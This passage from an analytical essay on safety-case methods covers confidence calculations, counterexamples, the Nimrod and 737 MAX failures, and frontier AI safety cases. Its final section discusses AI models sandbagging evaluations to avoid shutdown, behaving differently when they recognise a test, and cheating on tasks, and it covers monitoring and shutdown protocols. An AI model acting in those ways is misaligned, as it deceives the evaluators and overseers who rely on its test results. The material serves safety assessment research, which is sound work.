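- insufficient: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09
- uncertain: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- in conflict: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19

Dropping the conflict and dividing the rest by 0.81 gives 0.815 sufficient, 0.111 insufficient and 0.074 uncertain. The two items together support the claim better than either does alone.

If the subclaims cover different parts of the conclusion, such as different hazards, the method takes a weighted average of their ratings. If another hazard has a rating of 0.8 and both hazards count equally, the claim that the developers have dealt with all hazards has a sufficiency of about 0.807. Ayoub and colleagues do not state exactly when an argument passes, but they reject one whose uncertainty is very high compared with its sufficiency.

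### A separate argument for confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon propose splitting a safety case into two arguments, which keeps uncertainty explicit without necessarily putting a number on it. The safety argument covers how the developers have dealt with the hazards, and the confidence argument covers why anyone should trust the safety argument.

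For a hospital pump, the safety argument might cite trials in which the alarm sounded whenever the sensor detected a blockage. The confidence argument would cover whether the testers calibrated their equipment, worked independently of the designers and ran enough trials. Developers connect the two arguments at "assurance claim points", which are marked on the diagram's links from claims to their supporting claims, evidence or context. At each point they identify "assurance deficits", meaning gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence, and argue that any that remain are tolerable.

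Much of this material would appear in Assurance 2.0 as sideclaims and residual doubts. But a sideclaim is a premise, so the conclusion does not follow without it. Keeping material in a separate confidence argument makes the safety argument shorter and easier to follow, but someone who reads only the safety argument may not notice how much it depends on the calibration of a gauge.

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* rejects a separate confidence argument as unnecessary. It argues that if every step has a stated justification, justified confidence in the premises and justifications "automatically implies confidence in the conclusion". The paper is right that developers can write the reasons beside the steps they concern. But confidence in the conclusion is not automatic in a large argument, because many small doubts can add up to a large one. A separate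 confidence argument does not solve this either, unless some part of it considers all the doubts together.

In the approach of Nair, Walkinshaw, Kelly and de la Vara, an analyst answers a questionnaire about each item of evidence. A tool then builds a confidence argument and calculates a rating from it, using a method related to Dempster–Shafer theory. According to Graydon and Holloway, the confidence argument needs at least 51 elements for each item of evidence in the main argument.

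Four of the questions concern the hazard log, the record of known hazards: whether someone other than its writer checked it, whether the team's manager is identified, whether there are records of who attended hazard workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine a log written by one hopelessly incompetent safety engineer and checked by another. Someone could still truthfully answer yes to all four questions, because records showing that the engineers are incompetent count as information on competence. The method could then give very high confidence that the log is trustworthy.

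### Graydon and Holloway's review

That example comes from Graydon and Holloway, who reviewed 12 methods at NASA's Langley Research Center. Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or something related to it, and one uses weighted averages. The reviewers first looked for evidence that each method gives trustworthy results. They then tried to reproduce its published example and changed the example to see whether the method would give implausible results. Wherever they could, they kept the original weights and formulas, so that a method's defenders could not easily accuse them of misusing it.

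The reviewers found counterexamples for nine of the methods. The other three can't be said to have passed, because two had no worked example that the reviewers could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for constructing a counterexample.

#### Strong claims that outvote a weak one

The method of Ayoub and colleagues averages over hazards, so Graydon and Holloway tried it on a version of the system with more hazards, 21 in all. Formal verification shows that the developers have eliminated 20 of these, with a sufficiency of 0.8 for each. The evidence for the last hazard is the fault tree analysis and test results described above. The method gives the top claim a value of 0.801.

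Suppose someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so the proof does not show what it was meant to show. The proof's sufficiency falls to 0.05 and its insufficiency rises to 0.9. The top claim is that *all* the hazards are dealt with, but its rating only falls to 0.765, because the 20 other hazards outweigh the bad proof. In another variant, all the proofs are good, but operating experience shows that the last hazard occurs far more often than the limit allows. The top claim still gets 0.777. The argument would pass in both variants, since the uncertainty stays below 0.1.

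Other methods have the same weakness. Zeng, Lu and Zhong use a modified form of Dempster's rule, and their example includes four safety requirements. When Graydon and Holloway gave three of these requirements very strong support and the fourth almost none, the method still assigned more than 97% of belief to "very high" confidence that the software's contribution to hazards was acceptable.

They also show that a rating can depend on how analysts count hazards. Going back to the case with one bad proof, they treat 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the top claim's sufficiency collapses from 0.765 to 0.079 and that the method would now reject the argument. But this figure seems to be a slip. Only three hazards remain, and the method's formula divides by the total weight, so the average is

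(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

Dividing by 21 instead of 3 gives 0.079. With the correct figure, uncertainty is only about 0.075, so the method would probably still accept the argument. A weaker version of their point still holds, because changing only the wording moved the rating from 0.765 to 0.555.

#### A hazard list that hardly matters

The other counterexample concerns the network pattern of Zhao and colleagues. Their example argues that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. Analysts are 90% confident that both are gone and 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the network gives 89.460% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list:

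| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

An analyst who is practically certain that the list has left something out would still be 86% confident in the system.

The explanation lies in one table of the network, where an incomplete list makes the premises inadequate only 20% of the time if the missing information is obtainable, and never if it is not. The second value seems backwards, since a hazard is no safer because nobody can find out about it. Zhao and colleagues described the table as "very arbitrary" and wanted experts to discuss it. The published results also fit a 20% chance that the missing information is obtainable, but the printed input is 85%. With 85%, confidence in safety would fall to about 75% in the bottom row, which is less absurd but still far too high.

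Missing hazards have little effect on the network's result because someone entered small numbers in a probability table, and Bayes' theorem can't correct those inputs. Different numbers would have produced a sensible answer. The example therefore counts more against filling in a standard pattern without much thought than against Bayesian networks in general.

A network can also go wrong because of its structure. One from the European project SERENE calculates safety from two nodes, one for how often failures occur and one for how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway compare a system whose worst failure is among its rarest with one whose worst failure is its most frequent. The second system has about a million times the risk of the first. The two systems have the same set of frequencies and the same set of severities, so the network gives both the same result, because it doesn't record which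 frequency belongs to which failure.

#### What the counterexamples establish

Graydon and Holloway do not claim that the underlying theories are wrong. A method that fails on some examples could still be better on average than unaided judgment, but they argue that its proponents would have to show this with experiments or historical studies. Until then, they see "no plausible justification" for relying on any of these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy.

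They also point out that most of the papers don't explain what to do with the result. Whether 80% confidence in a system's safety is enough depends on a threshold that nobody has specified. Carrying uncertainty through the argument therefore still requires a threshold, but moves it to the top claim.

### Does checking soundness first solve the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not threaten Assurance 2.0, because assessors check that a case is sound before they calculate anything. An assessor who knew about the bad proof would not accept that the developers had eliminated the hazard. The top claim would then be unsupported, and work on the case would stop until the developers fixed it. In the same way, nobody who had 0.1% confidence in the hazard list could accept a sideclaim that the list is complete. (They misquote the figure as 0.01%, which makes no difference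 to the argument.)

They concede that their averaging rule is not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, so they depend on the soundness check to catch it. They handle the hazard list better, even without the check, because they multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the sideclaim about the list. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5%, and 0.1% confidence in the list gives 0.09%.

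Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to the problem of counting hazards is less convincing. They consider two subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If ten subclaims at 95% replace the stronger one, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, and say that if developers divided a test campaign into ten parts, each part would provide less confidence than the whole. That is true of evidence, but a design that eliminates a hazard eliminates every part of it, so confidence in each part should be at least 95%. A better solution is to give each of the ten parts a tenth of the original weight, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

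The soundness check does deal with the extreme cases, but it is a human judgment without a fixed threshold, so assessors can disagree about the same hazard list. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the version with almost no confidence in the list, but they calculate a result for the version with 85% confidence and consider it appropriate. Since they calculate only for sound arguments, they must be assuming that somebody accepted the list at 85%. A stricter assessor with a threshold of 95% would have stopped before the calculation, and the method does not determine which assessor is right.

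Reviewers also miss mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 20 proofs has the wrong premises, and that reviewers catch 90% of the bad proofs and never reject a good one. About 0.5% of the proofs they accept will then be bad. If a case rests on 20 accepted proofs and the mistakes are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is bad. Without the review, the chance would be about 64%. But once the reviewers have accepted all 20 proofs, the deduction does not include the remaining 10% chance of error.

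The check isn't exclusive to Assurance 2.0 either. Ayoub and colleagues could require analysts to stop and investigate whenever any claim falls below some level, which would catch the bad proof just as well. Graydon and Holloway recommend something similar when they warn against relying solely on the calculated confidence to find problems in a safety case. Their counterexamples are a strong argument against basing a decision on a single number for the top-level claim, but a much weaker one against keeping the numbers, which assessors need to distinguish a claim that barely passed from one that passed easily.

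Bloomfield and Rushby complain more generally that most of these methods use a single calculation to check the logic, deal with objections and measure the strength of the argument. This explains the counterexamples well, because a bad proof is an objection that somebody has to resolve, and averaging turns it into a slightly lower score.

### Experiments and the views of practitioners

Only two of the 12 methods came with any empirical evidence. Cyra and Górski, who use Dempster–Shafer theory, asked 31 master's students to rate the conclusions of short arguments on a verbal scale. When a student rated the same conclusion again, the two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps, depending on the type of argument. The method's ratings typically differed from a student's by 0.66 to 1.10 steps.

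The method's results were therefore almost as consistent with the students' judgments as the students were with themselves. Graydon and Holloway find this encouraging, but note that Cyra and Górski used the experiment both to set the method's parameters and to test it, and do not explain how they kept the two uses separate. The students' judgments might also have been wrong, and a method that reproduces those judgments will reproduce their mistakes, although it was meant to improve on unaided judgment.

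Nair and colleagues instead presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral. Their answers are weak evidence, since people often try to please the researchers who question them, and the experts had no data on the method's accuracy.

Practitioners seem less enthusiastic about quantitative methods when nobody is presenting one to them. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2025), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people with experience of real assurance cases. Bloomfield and Rushby, summarizing this and similar studies, report that few participants showed much enthusiasm for quantitative methods. Some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number", and some that the results would be trustworthy. Such interviews can show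 whether people are likely to use these methods, but they don't test whether the methods work. Still, the doubts are reasonable given how little evidence the methods' inventors have offered.

Graydon and Holloway suggest three ways to get better evidence about whether a method works. Researchers could have several people apply it to the same argument to see whether their results agree. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that always gave "medium" confidence would pass. They could also have different teams write acceptable arguments for the same system, and check that the method does not give very different answers just because the arguments are organized differently. The most informative study would compare past confidence ratings with later accidents, but accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

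In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby support the new confidence rules with worked examples and their reply to the counterexamples, not studies of this kind. They hope that simple calculations, used alongside logic and a search for objections, will ease practitioners' doubts. The soundness check also needs testing. Researchers could plant known flaws, including a few bad proofs and incomplete hazard lists, in realistic cases and count how many of them reviewers find with and without the numbers.

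## Failures in which accepted premises were false

Checking an assurance case depends on people noticing when a premise is not good enough to accept. Official investigators have described in detail how people failed to do this for two aircraft, the RAF's Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The fire hazard on the Nimrod

RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) criticized BAE Systems, the manufacturer, which drew up the aircraft's safety case; the Ministry of Defence team that managed the work; and QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to give independent advice on it.

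Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, explains that fuel leaked onto a 400-degree pipe in the lower fuselage. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no automatic fire suppression. Poor design and later modifications had brought fuel and hot pipes close together, so this could have happened on any flight for decades.

The Nimrod safety case was the best chance to find the danger. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Haddon-Cave Review (quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

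The engineers had listed the danger as hazard H73. But BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was among these unfinished ones. The company also misled its customer about the state of the work when handing it over. These findings come from the Review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

According to Army Technology, the officer who led the ministry's team gave a different account. He said the analysis had graded the explosion "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action. Both accounts can be right if the team graded the hazard after BAE Systems had left it unclassified.

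Much of the work on the Nimrod safety case rested on a belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave found this belief widespread among the people involved and thought it had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as "archaeological" because engineers dug out old documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for gaps. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base took part, and few knew that the safety case existed.

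### How much 30 years of flying shows

The weight of a 30-year safety record depends on how likely a dangerous aircraft would be to produce the same record. Suppose a design flaw destroys one aircraft in the fleet every 30 years on average. The fleet would still have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a loss for 30 years. A design without the flaw would certainly avoid it, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2.7. Someone who started out 50% confident that the design did not have the flaw would end up 73% confident, which is far too low for a hazard that can kill everyone on board.

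Relying on the record also requires a sideclaim that the aircraft's condition and use would stay much the same. This was false because the Nimrods were getting older, the ministry kept postponing their retirement, and the RAF was using them heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

The record was worse than people assumed. Fuel had leaked repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, nobody monitored trends in the leaks or analyzed past duct failures. Engineers therefore had no good basis for calling a leak onto a hot pipe improbable.

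The same chapter describes a real case in which people explained away contrary evidence. In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns at the base ten years later.

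He also attributes part of the failure to budget cuts and constant reorganization, which distracted the people responsible for the aircraft. The ministry's logistics organization had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. Those conditions make it harder for people to reject a safety case and give them a reason to accept weaker evidence, although the budget doesn't affect whether fuel can reach a hot pipe.

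### Which part of the Nimrod's safety case failed

An argument that the Nimrod was safe because its engineers had dealt with every hazard would have been valid, but its premise was false. Anyone who read the list of hazards could have seen that 40% of them were still open. A simple program could also have found the problem by checking whether each hazard had a supporting argument.

Haddon-Cave cites a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. Kelly describes safety cases in which a box in the diagram contains the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with a reference to the hazard log, although the situation recorded in the log is more complicated. The step looks complete to anyone who does not open the log. In the Nimrod's case, the ministry approved the work during a PowerPoint presentation.

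Grading H73 as improbable filled the gap in the logic with a premise that had very weak support. The grade also served as a threshold for whether anyone had to do more about the hazard. A stricter threshold for catastrophic fires might have helped, but people who already believe an aircraft is safe can usually find a grade that meets it.

The deeper problem was the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". This belief acted as a very high prior, so poor evidence seemed good enough. Nobody examined the belief because nobody had to write it down as a claim. If the engineers had written "30 years of flying show that fuel will not reach the hot pipe", a mechanic who had spent years dealing with leaks could have refuted it.

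### The pilots in the 737 MAX argument

Boeing had to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that the 737 MAX's design met FAA regulations, and did so partly through safety assessments of individual systems. The aircraft had no formal assurance case, but these assessments still contained an argument whose premises could be false.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already pointing well above the direction of flight. Boeing added software called MCAS to bring the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. A high reading from either of two sensors could activate it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again after five seconds.

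The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US, reviewed how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, is based on preliminary information about two crashes. It describes four assumptions that Boeing made on the basis of FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognize the problem and could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way.
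- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

The third assumption, which came from an FAA guide to flight testing, was that pilots would act at once, so the extra forces would not last for any significant time.

Boeing concluded that an unintended activation was a "major" hazard. Under this classification, it could increase the crew's workload or make the airplane harder to control, but it was less serious than a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" failure. The reasoning was roughly as follows:

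- If MCAS activates by mistake, the pilots will recognize the problem and correct it at once.
- If they do so, the effects will be no worse than "major".
- Therefore, unintended activation is a "major" hazard.

Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. The testers moved the simulated stabilizer as MCAS would have moved it, so the pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel heavier controls and notice the nose going down. The testers did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor would have set off other warnings at the same time, including messages that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed, and a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall.

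### What happened in flight

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both airplanes one sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots were dealing with several other warnings. On the Lion Air flight MCAS did this more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew corrected it each time until the last few. The Ethiopian crew turned off the motor that moved the stabilizer, but by then the airplane was badly out of trim. They seem to have turned the motor back on shortly before the crash, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

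A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air airplane's previous flight. They corrected several unwanted movements before turning off the motor. They then turned it on again, saw the problem return, turned it off for good and landed safely. The crew had not responded at once in the way Boeing had assumed, though an assessor who looked only at the safe landing might have counted the flight as evidence for that assumption. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across all three flights and never matched the assumptions.

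The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, spoke of a gap between the assumptions and the crews' real experiences, Flight Safety Foundation reported.

### Which part of the 737 MAX argument failed

The classification follows from the two premises, but the first premise was false, and the simulator sessions could not have revealed this. Pilots who would struggle with five warnings at once may do well in a simulator that gives them none. Their success in the simulator was therefore almost as likely if the premise was false as if it was true, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

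In Assurance 2.0, the measured claim is that pilots coped with a moving stabilizer in a simulator, and the useful claim is that they will cope with an unintended activation in flight. Inferring the second from the first requires a sideclaim that the simulated cockpit produces the same displays and sounds as the real one would. Anyone who had written down this sideclaim could have checked it by asking what might cause an unintended activation and what else the same fault would do.

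The FAA's guidance contained a similar condition. It let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately, partly on the basis that the manufacturers had designed the controls and warnings to minimize crew mistakes. Boeing did not examine the combined effect of the warnings in its assessment or its simulator tests, so it relied on the assumption without fully checking the condition.

There were reasons to doubt the assumption. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry had reported that no method existed for estimating how likely crews were to make mistakes with a particular design. In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed in the Atlantic after a series of failure messages that did not help its crew find the cause. But the assumption was in the regulator's guidance, and Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for all its models. A premise that many people have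 accepted can look better supported than it is. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers of other airliners check their assessments for the same problem.

Boeing reconsidered the hazard in 2016, after extending MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots assessed the new version in a simulator, and the classification stayed the same. Repeating the assessment was sensible, but the session again left out the other warnings, so it could not expose the false premise.

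This mistake was especially harmful because the classification determined how strict the rest of the work had to be. Once Boeing and the FAA had accepted the false premise about pilots, Boeing had to show only that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a "major" hazard. The Nimrod's engineers did something similar when they graded the explosion improbable. Assessors should therefore be especially demanding about premises that determine how much evidence other premises need.

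### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Rushby thinks the main challenge for safety cases is doubt about our knowledge rather than doubt about logic. He calls software correct if it does what its requirements specify, and perfect if those requirements are also right. In his 2013 paper on logic and epistemology, he writes that every software-related incident in commercial aircraft had begun with flawed system requirements or a mismatch between the system requirements and the software requirements.

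Nothing in the NTSB's account of the 737 MAX accidents suggests that MCAS departed from its requirements. It received a high reading and moved the stabilizer. The mistaken premise was about the pilots, who are part of the software's environment, so a proof that the code met its specification would not have helped.

Rushby's advice to express knowledge as simple limits might have helped. "Pilots will take immediate action" is too vague to test properly, but a few simulator sessions could refute the claim that "pilots will stop the movement within a stated number of seconds, whatever other warnings are active."

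Rushby's diagnosis is right for the 737 MAX, but it fits the Nimrod less well, because there it mattered at least as much that people did not want to know. The fatal hazard was on the list, mechanics knew about the leaks, and a review team had warned in 1998 of falling standards. The engineers lacked knowledge mainly because they did not seek it from the people who had it. They also failed at a piece of logic that Rushby would regard as the easy part, since a program could have flagged every open hazard.

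Two disasters cannot show how often each part of an argument fails. Investigators look closely at arguments that preceded a crash, so a logical mistake that does no harm will probably go unnoticed.

### Fallacies in industrial safety cases

The 2006 study by Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease avoids this problem because it did not start from an accident. It found fallacies in all three industrial safety cases it examined.

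Three cases are too few to show how common fallacies are. Even if only half of all safety cases contained fallacies, all three cases in a random sample would contain them one time in eight. An argument with a fallacy can also have a true conclusion, so the study does not show how many of the systems were unsafe.

The large disagreement between the two reviewers of each case is more worrying. Thorough reviewers who agreed on what counts as a fallacy should have produced similar lists, so these reviewers either missed many fallacies or disagreed about what counts as one. In both situations, if one competent person reads a case and finds no fallacies, an evaluator still cannot be confident that it has none.

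### Leveson and the problem of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Developers who set out to show that a system is safe will nearly always find supporting evidence, and they have little reason to look for any other kind. She would rather engineers start by asking how the system could be dangerous.

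Haddon-Cave similarly calls military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe. He also warns about Goal Structuring Notation, which puts the desired conclusion at the top of the diagram from the start. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that nobody would take safety for granted. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

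However, the 737 MAX shows that starting from hazards isn't enough. Boeing analyzed the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake and still underestimated the danger. Leveson might not accept this as a fair test, since she has long criticized conventional hazard analysis for neglecting how people and machines interact. But the case suggests that people can make comfortable assumptions whatever method they use.

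Defenders of safety cases reply that someone independent should challenge them. Rushby treats confirmation bias as a main problem in evaluating assurance cases. Kelly observes that a safety case needs one person skilled at developing it and another skilled at criticizing it, and that the critic is too often missing.

The Nimrod was lost even though it had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. An independent adviser provides little protection if it does not examine the hazards. In Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector described a similar weakness, saying that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

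A stronger form of challenge is a counter-case, in which someone argues as persuasively as possible that the system is unsafe. A counter-case for the Nimrod might have started from the claim that fuel would eventually reach the hot pipe. The history of leaks, the temperature of the pipe and the lack of fire suppression would all have supported that claim, and the engineers would have needed a convincing answer. Assurance 2.0 includes some of this challenge in the main case by having reviewers raise defeaters. But whoever writes a counter-case may share the developers' assumptions. For example, someone who believed the FAA's guidance about pilots would probably have written a poor counter-case for the 737 MAX.

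Haddon-Cave supported keeping safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted them to be shorter and written by the organization that runs the risk, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

There is hardly any controlled evidence on either side of this dispute. Leveson complained that papers about safety cases mostly offered opinions or instructions instead of data on whether the cases work. The fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha has no comparison group. Supporters of prescriptive standards can point out that, as of 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airplane incident caused by faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements, even though DO-178C has no explicit argument. But he doubts how far that record applies to new kinds of systems and new methods of assurance.

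The Nimrod accident doesn't provide a controlled comparison either. The same people, under the same pressure and with the same belief that the aircraft was safe, might have done an equally careless hazard analysis. To separate the effect of the method from that of the people, researchers would have to give comparable teams the same flawed design, ask some to argue that it is safe and others that it is dangerous, and see which teams find the flaw.

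## Evidence in safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases for frontier AI are much newer than those for aircraft or reactors, and much of the published work is templates and sketches rather than finished cases for real models. Some early examples use an *inability argument*, which claims that a model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose this argument for cyberattacks because they consider it the simplest and best understood. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also sketches an inability argument, but does not claim that a real case built this way would be sufficient or sound. The main alternatives are a control argument, which relies on safeguards to contain a capable model, and a trustworthiness argument, which claims that the model will behave well even though it could do harm.

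### A template for cyber misuse

The top claim of the template is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional ones, which resemble attacks people have seen before, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, developers work through four steps:

1. They describe the ways in which a model could help an attacker. Each description combines a kind of attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert looking for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
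2. They choose "proxy tasks", exercises that are practical to run and should predict how useful the model would be in a real attack.
3. They find out how well people with different levels of skill do on these tasks without the model.
4. They test the model and check that it would not raise a non-expert to the next level, which the template calls a "cybersecurity apprentice".

Developers have to cover at least the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is inductive and would fail for a model with uneven abilities, which might struggle with a beginner's exercise but do well at part of a much harder attack.

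Because nobody can write tests for attacks they haven't imagined, the template relies on developers to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary.

The template does not put a number on "unacceptable" risk. Goemans and colleagues think a number would imply more rigor than the field has reached. They also acknowledge that their claims are binary, which implies that a claim is "100% true" once developers substantiate it. They suggest that others try assigning a probability to each claim, and Barrett and colleagues did so three months later.

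### Failing a test as evidence of safety

An inability argument requires the model to fail its tests, whereas the software in the earlier example had to pass its tests to support the claim that it was correct. Careless testing therefore makes the model look safer. Evaluators might give it poor instructions or leave out a tool that a real attacker would use, and it would get a low score for reasons unrelated to its ability. In a checklist for developers, Barrett and colleagues give the example of someone who notices that their proxy task is especially hard and replaces it with an easier one.

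The measured claim in the template is that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline. Barrett and colleagues are willing to give this a probability of 1, since it only reports the result. The useful claim is that the model cannot help a non-expert carry out an attack. To get from one to the other, developers need several sideclaims:

- The proxy tasks are a good guide to real attacks.
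- The baselines reflect what real attackers can do.
- The evaluators brought out the model's full ability, which researchers call "elicitation".

For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to elicit a model's capabilities by trying many instructions, giving it extra tools and training it further on relevant examples, until more effort brings little improvement. Even then, an attacker may later find a better technique or have private data that the evaluators lacked, so Goemans and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin by setting the capability threshold conservatively.

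How much a low score shows depends on how often a capable model would get one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without the ability scores below the baseline 95% of the time, and that a model with the ability does so 20% of the time because of poor elicitation or unrepresentative tasks. The likelihood ratio is 4.75, so an assessor who started at 50% would be about 83% confident that the model lacks the ability. To reach 99%, she would need results from tests that no more than about 1% of capable models would fail. Running more tests of the same kind may not help much, because they would probably miss the ability for the same reasons.

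A model can also make test results misleading by "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly, for instance to avoid being shut down. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of this. As a safeguard, they suggested training the model further on examples of good solutions, which should make it harder for the model to hide its ability. But they acknowledged that this could fail if the examples did not suit the model.

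A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Its test results could then be unrepresentative however closely the tasks resemble real attacks, so assessors would need separate evidence about whether the model can tell tests from real use.

If a model cheats on some tasks, its measured score depends on how the evaluators count the cheating, so they have to report the scoring rule with the result. In an inability argument, it would be unsafe to count cheating as failure, because a model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it honestly.

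### Taking a system offline within seven days

Barrett and colleagues expanded the part of the template about novel attacks. In their hypothetical example, the developers claim that they can detect a novel type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. Three claims support this:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developers update the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
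- They take the system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

The days add up to seven, but people might lose time between activities. The argument therefore has a sideclaim that the activities follow each other without delay, which makes the step deductive.

The third claim is ambiguous. A safety claim can become false long before anyone notices, and developers cannot promise to act within a day of an event they do not know about. They presumably mean that they will act within a day of the updated safety case *showing* that the claim is false. Barrett and colleagues sometimes found the exact wording of the original template hard to interpret, and they recommend standard terms for such cases.

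The evidence for the third claim is a successful test of the emergency protocol. A sideclaim states that the test was representative of real conditions. A defeater challenges this sideclaim with evidence that decision-makers do not follow such protocols when they are under pressure to keep a system online. A drill can show that engineers know how to switch the system off, but it is much weaker evidence that executives will let them do so when customers depend on the system and the evidence of danger is disputed. The simulator tests for the 737 MAX had a similar weakness because they left out the alarms that made the real situation difficult.

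Barrett and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could oversee decisions to shut down. In the example, the system may stay online for five days while people update the safety case. Developers could instead suspend the system as soon as they detect a serious attack and update the case afterwards. They would then need a much weaker claim about how quickly they can update the case.

The first claim, that monitoring detects attacks within one day, faces a stronger defeater, because novel attacks by people have sometimes gone undetected for weeks. Barrett and colleagues think this defeater is probably true. But to illustrate how Assurance 2.0 handles residual doubts, they suppose that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns only how quickly monitoring detects an attack. Assessors would then ignore that doubt when they weigh the evidence. Since the claim is about speed, ignoring doubts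 about speed leaves very little of it to assess.

The method also requires showing that the risk from a residual doubt is small. Barrett and colleagues point out that this may be impossible for a novel attack, since nobody knows in advance what it would do. They suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing every attack.

Taking the system offline in seven days is also useful only if an attack cannot do too much damage first. Another part of the example starts from the measured claim that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after its detection. The developers infer from this the useful claim that an AI-enabled attack would not do so either. The measured claim leaves out losses before detection, which could be large if the attack went unnoticed for weeks. It also describes attacks by people, and an attack that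 is novel because of AI may spread faster or affect more targets. The developers would need a theory of why the historical limit still applies, and Barrett and colleagues leave a place for one in the argument. They also note that the example considers only monetary harm.

### Confidence in the seven-day claim

Barrett and colleagues assigned hypothetical probabilities to the evidence and the sideclaims. They multiplied the two to get the confidence in each claim:

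| Claim | Given the evidence | Sideclaim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Updated case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| System offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
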